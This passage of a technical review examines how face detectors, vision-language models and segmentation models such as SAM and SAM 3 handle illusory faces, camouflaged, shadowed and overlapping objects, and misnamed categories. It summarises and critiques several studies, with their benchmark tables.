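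Twenty-two people then looked at the pictures while sensors recorded the magnetic fields of their brains. At first, brain activity resembled the response to real faces more for illusory faces than for similar objects. Within about 250 milliseconds, illusory faces produced much the same activity as ordinary objects. Wardle and colleagues suggest that the brain first uses a loose test that misses few real faces but produces false alarms, which the brain then quickly corrects.

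A face detector's single score can't express both responses, so a low score for the socket doesn't show whether the network registered the resemblance.

### How detectors respond to illusory faces

In *Understanding Fake Faces*, Natsume, Inoue and colleagues (2018) collected 1,313 photographs of face-like objects and ran two face detectors on them. Viola–Jones reported a face in 14 of these photographs (1.06 percent) and in 11 of 1,313 pictures without faces, so it hardly responded to the illusory faces. A neural network reported a face in 7.09 percent of the face-like objects and 1.83 percent of the pictures without faces. Both detectors found about 87 percent of the real faces in a set of celebrity portraits.

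The detectors also produced false alarms on ordinary pictures of objects and places, but most of these didn't look like faces to people. So people and detectors both find faces that aren't there, but usually in different pictures. Some of the detectors' false alarms may have been real faces, because Natsume and colleagues used a segmentation model to remove pictures of people, and it could have missed some.

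Illusory faces and real faces share features that a network can learn. A classifier trained on illusory faces and ordinary objects, but no real faces, recognised 83 percent of the real faces in a small test.

Hamilton and colleagues built a larger collection, Faces in Things, of about 5,000 annotated images. They searched billions of captioned web images for phrases such as "accidental faces" and removed pictures with real human or animal faces. One annotator drew a box around each illusory face and recorded what it resembled and how hard it was to spot. The annotator judged only 47 percent of the faces to be accidental, so many of the others may have been designed to look like faces.

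The team tested two versions of RetinaFace, one built on the small network MobileNet and the other on the larger ResNet-50. They fine-tuned each version on several kinds of picture and measured its average precision (AP) on illusory faces not used in training. During fine-tuning, 90 percent of the pictures came from the new collection and the rest from WIDER FACE, to preserve the detector's ability to find human faces.

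| Fine-tuning | MobileNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 | 2.8 |
| Human faces | 9.8 | 3.6 |
| Animal faces | 16.7 | 15.4 |
| Illusory faces | 33.9 | 27.1 |
| Animal and illusory faces | 36.4 | 31.7 |

*AP in percent on illusory faces, from Hamilton and colleagues.*

The low scores in the first row mean that the detector responds differently from people, but this is not a fault in a detector meant to find human faces. On a camera that focuses on people, the higher scores in the lower rows would mean more false alarms.

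The best score is only 36.4 percent, and part of the shortfall may come from the annotations. A second person might have drawn the boxes elsewhere or seen no face in some of the pictures. Without a second set of annotations to provide a human score, we can't tell from the table how far the detectors are from human performance.

### What the gain from animal faces means

Training on real animal faces raised the detectors' scores on illusory faces in both versions, although the test pictures contained no real animals. The failure to detect face-like objects is therefore not a fixed limit of this kind of network. More training on human faces barely helped, and most of the blur, noise and weather effects that Hamilton and colleagues added to pictures of human faces didn't help much either. A few changes, including motion blur and a filter that keeps only edges, helped slightly.

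Training on illusory faces also improved the detection of animal faces more than the other methods did. In a detector fine-tuned on both, the numerical descriptions of animal and illusory faces were close together, while those of human faces formed a separate group.

The team says that training on animal faces closes about half the gap between detectors fine-tuned on human faces and those fine-tuned on illusory faces. This is true for ResNet-50, which gained 11.8 of a possible 23.5 points, but MobileNet gained 6.9 of 24.1 points, or 29 percent.

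Hamilton and colleagues suggest that pareidolia arose because human ancestors needed to notice the faces of predators and prey as well as those of other people. A visual system broad enough to find all of these would sometimes find a face in a tree trunk. Their experiment shows that learning a broader category of face can produce some pareidolia in a network, but not that this happened in human evolution, partly because they didn't try other ways of broadening the category, such as training on drawings, dolls or masks. The gain may also come largely from illusory faces that look like animals, which make up nearly a quarter of the collection, but Hamilton and colleagues don't report results for these separately.

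Gupta and Dobs (2025) offer another explanation in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*. They trained five networks of the same design on different tasks and showed them the 96 photographs from the brain study. Three learned to sort objects into 423 categories, with or without also learning a face task. The other two learned to tell individual people apart but not to sort objects.

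The researchers measured how closely each layer of each network matched an ideal grouping, with illusory faces placed alongside real ones and apart from ordinary objects. The correlation with this ideal reached 0.31 in the network trained only on object categories and 0.25 in the one trained on both object categories and individual people. It never exceeded 0.13 in the two networks not trained on object categories. Learning to categorise objects was therefore enough to make a network treat illusory faces somewhat like real ones, even without training on a face task.

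Gupta and Dobs then covered parts of each illusory face to see which ones made a network classify it as a face. Only the network trained on both object categories and individual people relied especially on the "eyes", as people do. The study used only 32 illusory faces and one network for each kind of training, so these differences need to be replicated. This study and the one on animal faces both fit a simpler idea, that a network responds to illusory faces when it has learned about more than human faces.

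Research on monkeys can't settle the evolutionary question either. Rhesus macaques look longer at pictures of face-like objects than at other pictures, which suggests that pareidolia is older than humans. But in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024) found that a brain response to such a picture needn't mean that the monkey sees a face. They recorded from macaque brain areas with many cells that respond strongly to faces. These cells also responded more to objects with illusory faces than to similar objects without them, but their responses hardly followed human ratings of how face-like each picture was.

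The cells responded mainly to the object parts that serve as eyes. When the monkeys saw only the quarters of the picture that contained the "eyes", the cells kept 75 to 78 percent of their preference for face-like objects. People needed the whole arrangement to see a face. They gave the same quarters an average face rating of 1.1 out of 10, compared with 7.2 for the whole pictures.

### A mathematical model of illusory faces

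People see faces in some clouds and stains but not in most of them. Hamilton and colleagues explain this with a simple probability model. The model divides a face into four regions, for the left eye, right eye, nose and mouth, and assumes that the four corresponding kinds of feature occur at random in a pattern. An illusory face appears if each region contains exactly one feature of the right kind and none of the other three.

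Let λ be the average number of features of each kind in a region. If the features occur independently, the Poisson distribution gives the probability that a region contains exactly *n* features of one kind:

P(*n*) = λⁿ × e^(−λ) / *n*!

The probability of exactly one feature of the right kind is therefore λ × e^(−λ), and the probability of no feature of a particular wrong kind is e^(−λ). Since there are three wrong kinds, the probability that a region is correct is

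λ × e^(−λ) × e^(−λ) × e^(−λ) × e^(−λ) = λ × e^(−4λ).

All four regions must be correct at once, so the probability of a face is

P(face) = (λ × e^(−4λ))⁴ = λ⁴ × e^(−16λ).

The paper's general formula omits one factor of e^(−λ) for each region, but its example with four features has the correct exponent of −16λ.

The factor λ⁴ grows as the pattern gets busier, because all the necessary features are more likely to be present. The factor e^(−16λ) shrinks, because features of the wrong kind are more likely to be present too. The product is largest when the slope of its logarithm, 4 ln λ − 16λ, is zero. That slope is 4/λ − 16, so the maximum is at λ = 1/4. At that rate, a region contains one feature on average, counting all four kinds.

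The maximum probability is (1/4)⁴ × e^(−4), or about 1 in 14,000. The probability is about 25 times lower in a plainer pattern with λ = 0.05 and more than 600 times lower in a busier one with λ = 1.

These probabilities are for a face at one particular place and size. If a viewer could find a face at any of 14,000 combinations of place and size in a picture, the best rate would give about one illusory face per picture on average. This may be why people find faces in clouds fairly often, although any particular patch of cloud almost never contains one.

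The assumption that features occur independently is reasonable for stains and clouds but not for many manufactured objects. Car headlights come in pairs, and every socket of a given type has its holes in the same places. Such objects can produce far more illusory faces than the formula predicts. People may also accept a face with an extra mark on the cheek, which the model would reject.

Hamilton and colleagues developed a second model, which describes an image as a sum of random patterns, from coarse to fine. A sum of only a few coarse patterns can't look much like a face. When there are many patterns, almost all of them must have roughly the right strength to form a face, which becomes less likely with each extra pattern. This model also predicts the most illusory faces at a medium level of complexity.

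### Faces in random noise

To test this prediction, Hamilton and colleagues made noise images at nine levels of complexity, from smooth blobs to fine grain. Fourteen people each viewed 90 images three times and reported how many human or animal faces they saw, from 0 to 9. All of them reported the most faces at or near the same medium level. The researchers also ran the fine-tuned detectors on 5,000 noise images and counted every box with a confidence above 10 percent. The detectors also produced the most boxes on images of medium complexity.

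The participants spent almost as long looking at the finest noise as at coarser noise, so they hadn't simply given up on it. The eye's weak response to very fine detail could also produce a drop at the fine end of the scale. The team tested this by showing two more people the images at half the size, which made every detail finer. They found a similar pattern, but two people are too few to rule out this explanation.

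The peak fits both models, but it isn't strong evidence for either. Many other explanations predict a peak, because a nearly uniform image has no features to match and very fine noise contains few large shapes. The models also don't predict exactly where the peak will be. For the human data, the team adjusted the second model's parameters until its curve fitted the results.

Viola–Jones also produced the most face detections in noise images of medium complexity, but it detected hardly any of the illusory faces in Natsume's photographs. A peak at medium complexity therefore doesn't show that a detector responds to face-like objects as people do.

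The word "pareidolia" has recently gained another meaning in computer vision. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses it for smooth patterns, unrelated to faces, that some image encoders produce internally when they process white noise.

### Testing models with the face removed

A vision-language model can be asked what kind of face an object resembles, so it could in principle provide information that a detector's single score can't. But an answer of "human" doesn't prove that the model responded to the face-like arrangement. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (Chen, Soydaner and Saunders, 2026) tested this by removing the arrangement from pictures in the Faces in Things collection and asking the same question about them.

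They first ran RetinaFace on 4,522 regions that contain illusory faces, and it accepted 51 (1.1 percent) as faces. This rate can't be compared directly with the AP scores above, because AP also counts boxes with low confidence and the team used a different version of the detector. RetinaFace accepted 2.5 percent of the regions the annotator had described as human-like and 0.7 percent of the others, so its responses partly followed human perception.

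The pictures were cropped tightly around each illusory face, and Chen and colleagues don't report how often RetinaFace detects real faces cropped the same way. The cropping could therefore explain some of the rejections, especially as RetinaFace also missed many large, real faces in the test of distinctive appearances.

For the main comparison, the researchers chose 400 illusory faces that the annotator had described as something other than human. They paired each face with three controls from the same photograph. The background control was a crop from elsewhere in the scene. For the scrambled control, they cut the face region into 64 tiles and shuffled them, which kept the colours and textures but destroyed the arrangement. The average-colour control was a plain patch.

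The models had to choose among "human", "animal", "cartoon", "alien" and "other". The standard wording defined the first four as kinds of face, so "human" meant "a human face", and defined "other" as "none of the above". LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM answered in words, while two versions of CLIP chose the category whose written description best matched the picture.

| Model | Illusory face | Background | Scrambled | Average colour | Real faces |
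|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0 | 12.2 | 25.0 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2 | 51.5 | 59.0 | 100 | 100 |
| SmolVLM | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 93.0 |
| CLIP, smaller version | 18.8 | 28.2 | 86.0 | 31.0 | 70.6 |
| CLIP, larger version | 43.8 | 50.5 | 86.8 | 86.8 | – |

*Percentage of pictures that each model called "human", from Chen and colleagues.*

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL both labeled more than half of the illusory faces human, so the two models would look similar without the controls, which were scrambled regions and plain patches. LLaVA-1.5 labeled scrambled regions human much less often and plain patches never, so its answers depended at least partly on how the parts were arranged. Qwen2-VL labeled scrambled regions human slightly more often than illusory faces, and it labeled every plain patch human.

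When the researchers asked Qwen2-VL to describe 20 of the plain patches, it described a person in all of them. It also answered "human" when they asked the question without a picture. Its answers for plain patches therefore came from the wording of the question and patterns learned in training, not from a low threshold for detecting faces.

Calling a face-like socket "human" could be an error or a difference in interpretation, depending on whether the label should describe the object itself or what it resembles. Only one annotator's judgement supports "animal" or "cartoon" as the right answer. A plain patch neither contains a person nor resembles one, so "human" is wrong under either interpretation.

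SmolVLM labeled 93 percent of the real faces human but only 4.8 percent of the illusory ones, making it the best of the models in the table at distinguishing people from face-like objects. But it put almost nine in ten illusory faces in the "other" category, so its labels rarely reflected the resemblance that the annotator saw.

People depend on the arrangement more consistently than most of these models do. When Sharma and colleagues cut pictures of illusory faces into quarters and shuffled them, the average face rating fell from 7.2 to 1.8 out of 10. Among people who said they never tried to mentally reassemble the pictures, it fell to 0.9, about the same as for ordinary objects. The ratings can't be compared directly with the models' percentages, and the models' pictures had 64 pieces instead of four. But shuffling removed nearly all the illusion for people, while both versions of CLIP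 classified shuffled pictures as human much more often than intact ones.

### How the wording changes the answer

Chen and colleagues also changed the category descriptions while keeping the pictures the same. Given only the five category names, LLaVA-1.5 classified 11 percent of the illusory faces and 12 percent of the plain patches as human. With the standard definitions, these figures were 59 and 0 percent.

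A third wording included a note that the picture might contain a face-like pattern and widened "human" to include human-like patterns. With this wording, LLaVA-1.5 labeled 96 percent of the illusory faces as human, along with every plain patch. Its answers therefore seemed to depend on the presence of a face under one wording but not on the picture at all under another.

The wider definition could justify classifying more face-like objects as human, but not plain patches. Qwen2-VL classified none of the plain patches as human when given only the category names, but all of them as human under the other two wordings. SmolVLM's answers hardly changed across the wordings.

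The description of "other" was especially important for CLIP because the model always assigns a picture to the closest description, even if none fits well. "None of the above" doesn't describe anything visible, so CLIP usually put a shuffled picture in one of the face categories.

The researchers then wrote four descriptions for each category, including "a random object without any face" for "other". The share of scrambled regions that the smaller CLIP model put in "other" rose from 0.5 to 62 percent. Both CLIP models labeled intact illusory faces as human more often than they did any of the controls. This suggests that many of CLIP's earlier answers came from a poor set of choices rather than from detecting a face in the shuffled tiles.

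Several models still favoured "human" over other kinds of face. Of the faces that the annotator had described as animals, LLaVA-1.5 called 45 percent human. Chen and colleagues attribute this to training on captioned pictures, in which the word "face" usually refers to a person's face. CLIP's text encoder supports this explanation, because it places the phrase "a face" closer to "a human face" than to the descriptions of the other categories. A proper test would require training the same model on captions with a different mix of human and non-human faces.

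Suggestion affects people too. Lin and colleagues cite experiments in which people who expected to see faces or letters reported them in about a third of pure-noise images. A model told to look for a face should therefore be compared with a person given the same instruction. Chen and colleagues didn't ask people their question, so we don't know how much people and models differ under each wording.

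The vision-language models in this test are also small, and none is among the newest. Those that answer in words have about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Larger, current systems may not fail in the same ways. Gemini's answers in Krútilová's pilot study also varied with the question, but she used too few pictures to show how much wording still affects newer models. The same controls would work on any model that can answer the question.

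## Overlapping, camouflaged and shadowed objects in segmentation

To outline an object, a segmentation model has to group the regions that belong together, such as a person's face, sleeve and hand. It also has to separate figure from ground, which means determining which side of an edge is the object and which is the background. This is easy in most photographs because colour, edges and shape all support the same outline. But these cues can support the wrong outline when bodies overlap, an animal matches its surroundings or a hard shadow falls across the scene.

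### How the wrong parts end up together

People tend to group parts of a picture that are close together, have a similar colour or brightness, or have edges that continue one another smoothly. Psychologists have studied these tendencies, called Gestalt principles, for over a century. *Dual Thinking and Logical Processing* (Dayanandan, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) presents a collection of photographs in which these tendencies mislead people. In one, shade makes a hand look like the shirt beside it, and their edges form a single smooth curve, so the hand seems to be part of the shirt. In another, someone else's legs seem to belong to a child because they are nearby and look similar. The familiar shape of a body probably adds to this second error, since a head, a trunk and two legs make a complete one.

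In a photograph of two women, viewers at first mistake a shadow for one woman's skirt, which is a figure-ground error. They then realise that the shadow is part of the background. The shadow has a real edge, which a model should detect, but it isn't the edge of any clothing.

No viewer or program could test every possible outline. A picture of 640 by 640 pixels has 409,600 pixels, and each can be inside or outside a mask, so the number of possible masks is 2 to the power of 409,600. If the pixels first form 20 larger parts, such as a sleeve or a shoe, only 2 to the power of 20 combinations remain, or about a million. Dayanandan and colleagues prove that the fastest search tries the most probable combination first. If the combination in place *i* is correct with probability *p*ᵢ, the average number of attempts is

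*L* = 1 × *p*₁ + 2 × *p*₂ + 3 × *p*₃ + …

Trying three combinations with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 in that order takes an average of 1.25 attempts, compared with 2.75 in the reverse order. The proof shows why a quick first guess is useful even if it is sometimes wrong, but it doesn't show that people search this way. In this example, a system that never checks its first guess is wrong one time in five. On photographs chosen because the most likely combination is wrong, it would fail almost every time.

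### The Human Confusion Dataset

Dayanandan and colleagues built the Human Confusion Dataset from such photographs. Ten people, seven of them online workers, searched the web for phrases such as "confusing photos". The team removed duplicates and synthetic images, and kept 1,000 pictures in which the confusion involves one of the 80 kinds of object outlined in COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. More than 350 of these pictures also appear in LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned web images, so some models may have been trained on them.

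The researchers then showed the pictures, in batches of 100 or 200, to 100 people. They asked whether anything in each picture was confusing, whether people had recognised the correct interpretation immediately, and whether they would have noticed the confusion without the label "confusing". On average, people found 96 percent of the pictures confusing and said they recognised the correct interpretation immediately in about 52 percent. For many pictures, they thought they might have missed the confusing part without a warning. For example, a camouflaged bird was hard to find until someone mentioned where it was.

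Dayanandan and colleagues conclude that people form a fast first impression and then check it for errors. The skirt example fits this well, but the percentages are weaker evidence because they come from what people remembered, whereas the study of objects in unusual poses used timed viewing. Someone who recognised the right interpretation at once may never have seen the wrong one. The viewers also knew that the pictures were supposed to be confusing, which probably raised the 96 percent figure.

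Dayanandan and colleagues scored the confusing region separately when they tested segmentation models, because an ordinary test can miss errors there. If the woman in the skirt photograph covers 20,000 pixels and the shadow covers 3,000, a mask that includes both has an IoU of 20,000 / 23,000, or 0.87, with the correct mask, and would ordinarily count as a success. The researchers instead looked for a mask that matched the object with an IoU above 0.73, then measured how much of the confusing region it covered. If the region doesn't belong to the object, covering less than 25 percent of it counts as correct, and covering more than 70 percent counts as the error that people make at first. This automatic scoring agreed with human judgement in 95 percent of cases.

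The team ran the models, all trained on COCO, on 983 of the pictures. The most accurate model, which uses the Swin Transformer image encoder, was correct on only 34 percent. Every model failed on 48 percent. On the remaining 18 percent, the Swin model failed but at least one other model succeeded, so the models don't all make the same mistakes.

| Source of confusion | Segmentation models: correct | Segmentation models: same error as people's first impression | Vision-language models: correct |
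|---|---|---|---|
| Figure and ground | 24–40 | – | – |
| Separate pieces that look like one object | 23–66 | – | – |
| Parts of different sizes | 6–17 | 56–81 | 20–63 |
| Wrong number of parts | 3–10 | 56–62 | 49–79 |

*Percentage of pictures, from the lowest-scoring model to the highest, from Dayanandan and colleagues.*

The segmentation models did worst when a person could find the error by checking the parts. If a large arm and a small body have the outline of one person, the difference in size shows that they belong to two people. Likewise, a body with four legs must be two bodies. The models usually grouped such parts as one person. They also split single parts between two people, assigning each piece to the nearer person. Some models produced both the correct mask and a wrong one for the same object, although a pixel can belong to only one of them.

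Dayanandan and colleagues argue that these models lack the second stage in which people check a first impression. This fits the results well, but the experiment doesn't show what would fix the failures. The models learned from outlines of whole people, and nobody trained them to count legs or compare arm sizes. The team also doesn't report how the segmentation models score on ordinary photographs under the same strict rule, so we can't tell how much of the failure comes from the confusing content.

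Eleven vision-language models, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, answered questions about the pictures, such as how many people were in them, with a number or with yes or no. They did much better when the number of parts was wrong. When the researchers asked how many of a woman's legs were visible in one picture, eight models answered two and three answered four. Differences in size remained difficult. In the paper's example, all eleven models counted one person in the middle of the picture.

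Dayanandan and colleagues also asked three of these models similar questions about 1,000 ordinary COCO photographs. GPT-4o mini answered 94 percent correctly on the ordinary photographs and 70 percent on the confusing pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 93 to 65 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 from 89 to 62 percent. Because the questions were similar, these drops show that the confusing pictures themselves are harder for the models. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

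The scores don't show that vision-language models segment better than segmentation models, because the tasks were different. A model can answer yes-or-no questions correctly half the time by guessing, but it can't guess a mask with an IoU above 0.73. A model might also count two people correctly without being able to outline either of them.

### The first SAM on camouflage, shadows and glass

*SAM Struggles in Concealed Scenes* (Ji, Fan and colleagues, 2023) tested SAM on camouflaged objects about a week after SAM's public release. The test pictures came from CAMO, COD10K and NC4K, three collections of photographs in which the object resembles its surroundings. The researchers gave SAM no click or box, so it proposed masks all over the picture. They scored the mask whose IoU with the annotated object was highest.

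The paper reports the weighted F-measure, which runs from 0 to 1, combines precision and recall for pixels, and weights errors by their location. On COD10K, the smallest version of SAM scored 0.353, the middle one 0.655 and the largest 0.700, while HitNet, a network built for camouflage, scored 0.806. The gap was much wider on CAMO, where the largest SAM scored 0.594 and the best specialist model 0.832. For example, SAM failed to outline a mantis on a leaf and a seahorse in orange coral.

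Using the ground truth to choose the best mask makes SAM look better than it would in use, where there is no ground truth. But scoring only one mask can also make it look worse, because SAM often divided a partly covered object into several masks, as Ji, Fan and colleagues noticed. If a branch splits an owl into two pieces with 60 and 40 percent of its visible area, and SAM outlines each piece perfectly, the best single mask has an IoU of only 0.6, although the two masks together would be correct.

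Ji, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Segment Anything Is Not Always Perfect*, used the same selection method on a wider range of pictures and measured the mean absolute error, the average difference per pixel between the chosen mask and the ground truth. On SBU, a set of 700 test pictures of shadows, the largest SAM had an error of 0.183, compared with 0.029 for the best specialist. On COD10K, the errors were 0.054 for SAM and 0.029 for the best specialist. This measure depends on object size. If an animal covers 5 percent of the picture, a model that finds nothing has an error of only 0.05.

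SAM was much closer to the specialist models when the object stood out. On DUTS, a large collection of pictures with a conspicuous object, its error was 0.046, against 0.035 for the best specialist. The difference between general and specialist models therefore doesn't fully explain the large gap for shadows.

Adding many clicks didn't solve the shadow problem. Ji, Li and colleagues suspect that SAM's training masks mostly show foreground objects, which would make SAM less likely to outline a dark patch of pavement. They didn't test this, but it is plausible. It would make the failure partly a matter of convention, since an outline of the lawn is also a reasonable answer when a user clicks on a shadow on a lawn.

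The evidence on glass is much weaker. Ji, Li and colleagues ran SAM on Trans10K-v2, a set of images of transparent objects such as bottles and windows, but give only example pictures, with no score. In these, SAM usually located the objects and missed some of the finer details. This suggests that transparent objects were easier for it than shadows, but a few selected pictures can't show how often it succeeded.

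### Finding the object or finding its outline

Without a prompt, a model can fail on a camouflaged animal by never proposing a mask for it or by proposing one with a bad outline. A low score doesn't show which happened. *Boosting Segment Anything Model to Generalize Visually Non-Salient Scenarios* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to separate these failures because it tests the first SAM on the same three collections with different kinds of prompt, including ten random points inside the object, the exact box around it, and a slightly inaccurate box.

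The table combines their scores with the earlier ones for the same size of SAM. All are weighted F-measures.

| Collection | SAM, no prompt | SAM, ten points | SAM, inaccurate box | SAM, exact box | Best specialist, no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMO | 0.534 | 0.633 | 0.765 | 0.779 | 0.832 |
| COD10K | 0.655 | 0.665 | 0.751 | 0.771 | 0.806 |
| NC4K | 0.643 | 0.685 | 0.784 | 0.802 | 0.847 |

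*The scores without a prompt are from Ji, Fan and colleagues, and the others from Guo and colleagues.*

Giving SAM an exact box removes about four-fifths of its disadvantage compared with the specialists. Much of that disadvantage in the 2023 tests therefore came from failing to select the whole object, rather than from failing to follow its edge. The two teams ran SAM separately, so small differences may come from their software, but software seems unlikely to explain such a large effect.

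The ten points show that SAM also has trouble with the outline. They make clear where the animal is but not where it ends, and they raised the score on COD10K by only 0.01. A box does show where the animal ends on all four sides, which is part of the information needed to draw the outline. If an animal fills 60 percent of its box, a program that colours in the whole box has an IoU of 0.6. With an exact box, SAM's average IoU on COD10K was 0.746, which is better than 0.6 but less impressive than it sounds.

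Small errors in the box can matter more in real photographs taken in low light. Guo and colleagues tested SAM on 2,230 such photographs, and its average precision fell from 43.9 percent with an exact box to 29.8 percent with an inaccurate one. A user who draws a box by hand around a dark shape will therefore probably get worse masks than the usual scores suggest.

To study low contrast in more ordinary photographs, the team divided the objects in COCO according to how much they stand out:

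score = 1 − ½ × (contrast with the background + sharpness of the edge).

The contrast measure combines differences in colour and texture. An object with a score above 0.7 counts as hard to see. SAM's average IoU was slightly lower on these objects (0.732) than on the others (0.763). For boundary IoU, which counts only pixels near the outline, the gap was three times as large (0.572 against 0.666). Low contrast therefore mainly affected where SAM drew the edge. Part of the gap may arise because the hard-to-see objects are also smaller or have more complicated shapes.

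### Training SAM on difficult pictures

The other common response to these failures was to train SAM further. Chen, Zhu and colleagues introduced SAM-Adapter in *SAM Fails to Segment Anything?* (2023), in the same month as the first tests. An adapter is a small set of layers added to a large network to change what it does while leaving most of it unchanged. SAM-Adapter keeps SAM's image encoder fixed and adds a correction at each of the encoder's layers, computed partly from rapid changes of brightness in the picture, such as fine texture and edges. Chen, Zhu and colleagues also trained the part of SAM that draws the masks. The finished model needs no click or box.

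After training on 4,040 pictures from CAMO and COD10K, SAM-Adapter raised the weighted F-measure from 0.606 to 0.765 on CAMO's test pictures and from 0.701 to 0.801 on COD10K's. It scored higher on both collections than the specialist models Chen, Zhu and colleagues compared it with, and they say it beat the best existing methods. However, the best specialist models tested by Ji, Fan and colleagues scored higher than SAM-Adapter on both collections.

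The improvement on shadows was far larger. For these, Chen, Zhu and colleagues used ISTD, a collection with 1,330 training and 540 test pictures, and measured the balanced error rate:

balanced error = ½ × (percentage of shadow pixels missed + percentage of other pixels wrongly marked as shadow).

A program that never detects a shadow misses 100 percent of the shadow pixels and wrongly marks 0 percent of the others, so its balanced error, the average of the two, is 50. Plain SAM's balanced error was 40.5, not much better. SAM-Adapter's error was 1.4, slightly lower than the best specialist model's 1.6.

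The drop from 40.5 to 1.4 reflects learning what to outline as well as how to outline it better. Plain SAM's prompt was a box around the entire picture, which gives no hint that the user wants a shadow. SAM-Adapter had learned from 1,330 examples that a shadow was always the right answer. The drop therefore doesn't mean that plain SAM could hardly detect shadows. The gains on camouflage also come partly from learning what to outline, though to a lesser extent.

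Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested SAM-Adapter only on camouflage, shadows and medical pictures of polyps, so their results don't show whether it still works on ordinary photographs. Guo and colleagues measured this for other kinds of training. They collected 23,232 training pictures of camouflaged objects, polyps and objects in the dark. They made the dark pictures by darkening ordinary photographs with a neural network. They tested each model on similar pictures, on real pictures from collections they had not used in training, and on COCO.

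| What they trained | Similar pictures | New low-contrast collections | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain SAM) | 0.720 | 0.768 | 0.812 |
| All of SAM | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.443 |
| The mask decoder | 0.777 | 0.699 | 0.626 |
| One output token | 0.787 | 0.786 | 0.811 |
| New modules only (VNS-SAM) | 0.821 | 0.800 | 0.816 |

*Average IoU, from Guo and colleagues.*

Retraining all of SAM gave the best results on pictures like those in training, but nearly halved its IoU on COCO and barely helped on new collections of low-contrast pictures. Retraining only the decoder made SAM worse on both. A large improvement on pictures like those in training can therefore hide a large loss on other kinds of pictures.

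VNS-SAM, the team's own design, avoids this loss by leaving SAM's original weights unchanged. It adds modules that extract coarse and fine detail from SAM's encoder, and it learns to predict the object's edge along with its mask. On NC4K, a set of camouflage images not used in training, it reached an IoU of 0.834 when given ten point prompts, compared with 0.713 for plain SAM. Both models use the same encoder, so its features must already have contained much of the information that SAM's own decoder failed to use.

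Even added modules can reduce accuracy if their training is too narrow. With an exact box, plain SAM had an IoU of 0.780 on NC4K. Training VNS-SAM only on camouflage raised this to 0.825, but training it only on polyps lowered it to 0.730. Training it on everything gave the highest IoU, 0.830. VNS-SAM still produces SAM's original mask, so a user can use that instead.

Guo and colleagues didn't run SAM 2 or SAM 3, so these scores apply only to the first SAM and models built on it. The same prompt comparison would work for SAM 2.

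### When SAM 3 outlines an object but gives it the wrong name

Given a noun phrase, SAM 3 has to both recognise the object and outline it. In *TAG*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined which of these goes wrong, mainly using three established benchmarks: ADE20K (everyday scenes), Cityscapes (streets) and iSAID (aerial photographs). None of these was assembled to contain camouflage or confusing overlaps, so the results concern ordinary benchmark pictures. As of October 2026, they are among the newest evidence on how SAM 3 fails.

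In one picture, SAM 3 outlined a cushion almost perfectly, with an IoU of 93.2 percent, but labelled it a pillow. In another, its confidence in the correct category for a vehicle was below the threshold, so the entire vehicle was classified as background. Both errors affect a whole object rather than a few pixels along its edge.

Zhu and colleagues measured how much such errors matter by correcting one part of the output at a time. They ran SAM 3 with the name of every category in the benchmark, and its mean IoU on ADE20K was 37.5 percent. When they kept its masks but replaced its category choices with the correct ones, the score rose by 47.2 points, to 84.7 percent. When they instead combined perfect masks with SAM 3's own category scores, large errors remained, and the ADE20K result was worse than the original 37.5 percent. Recognition was clearly a larger problem than mask quality on these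 benchmarks.

Not all of the 47.2 points represent failures to recognise an object. Many people would call the same thing a cushion or a pillow, but ADE20K treats them as separate categories. If a user asks SAM 3 for "pillow" and gets a good mask of a cushion, that may be what the user wanted. It becomes an error when each pixel can have only one label and the model chooses "pillow". ADE20K has 150 categories, many of them similar. On Pascal VOC, which has 20 distinct kinds of object and a background category, unmodified SAM 3 reached a mean IoU of 83.5 percent. The pictures in the two datasets also differ, so the number of categories may not explain the whole difference.

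The team's remedy, also called TAG, supports their diagnosis. It leaves SAM 3's weights unchanged and adds 3.1 million trainable parameters, which adjust how the model interprets each category name for the given pictures. Training uses only a list of the categories in each picture, not outlines.

| Benchmark | SAM 3 | TAG, lists by a vision-language model | TAG, lists by people |
|---|---|---|---|
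| ADE20K | 37.5 | 47.0 | 52.7 |
| Cityscapes | 66.9 | 78.1 | 80.3 |
| iSAID | 27.6 | 57.4 | 61.4 |

*Mean IoU in percent, from Zhu and colleagues.*

These gains are large for a method trained without correct masks. SAM 3 must already have been able to outline many of the objects it mislabelled or suppressed. But TAG also learns how each benchmark uses its category names, so some of the improvement may come from matching the annotators' habits. When Zhu and colleagues reused parts of TAG for categories it hadn't trained on, results improved for most categories, but the gains were inconsistent and some categories got worse.

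In another experiment, the team corrected only SAM 3's presence score, its estimate of whether a category appears in the picture at all, and left the masks unchanged. On ADE20K, this raised panoptic quality, which combines correct recognition with the overlap of the masks, from 32.7 to 39.6. The full method reached 46.9, so the better presence score accounted for about half of the gain.

The first SAM had trouble outlining a camouflaged animal even with ten points marking its location, and SAM 3 may too. If so, correcting the category would help much less with camouflage than it did with the cushion. The benchmark averages can't be used to check this, because they don't separate objects that blend in from those that stand out.

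The averages also don't separate out mirrors and glass, where the correct label is often unclear. A window can show a tree behind it, so the same pixels belong to both. A mirror can show a person standing elsewhere in the room. In semantic segmentation, each pixel can have only one label, so a good mask of the reflected person counts as an error if the annotators labelled the whole area "mirror". A model that takes one phrase at a time could return one mask for "mirror" and another for "person", and a fair test would have to accept both.

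A researcher could find out which step fails by giving SAM 3 the same photograph twice, once with the object's name and once with a box around the object. If the box produces a good mask but the name produces none, the model can outline the object but fails to recognize it from the name. If both masks are poor, the model can't find the object's edge. A second photograph of the same object against a plain background would then show whether the camouflage or the glass is responsible.

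## Objects outside the label list, and whether the model signals doubt

SAM 3 can leave out an object it fails to recognise, but a conventional semantic segmentation network has to give every pixel a label from a list its developers chose before training. A network trained on Cityscapes, for example, has 19 labels, such as road, car and person. If a deer walks into the street, the network has to give the deer's pixels one or more of those labels, even though none is right.

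### Why an unknown object can get a confident label

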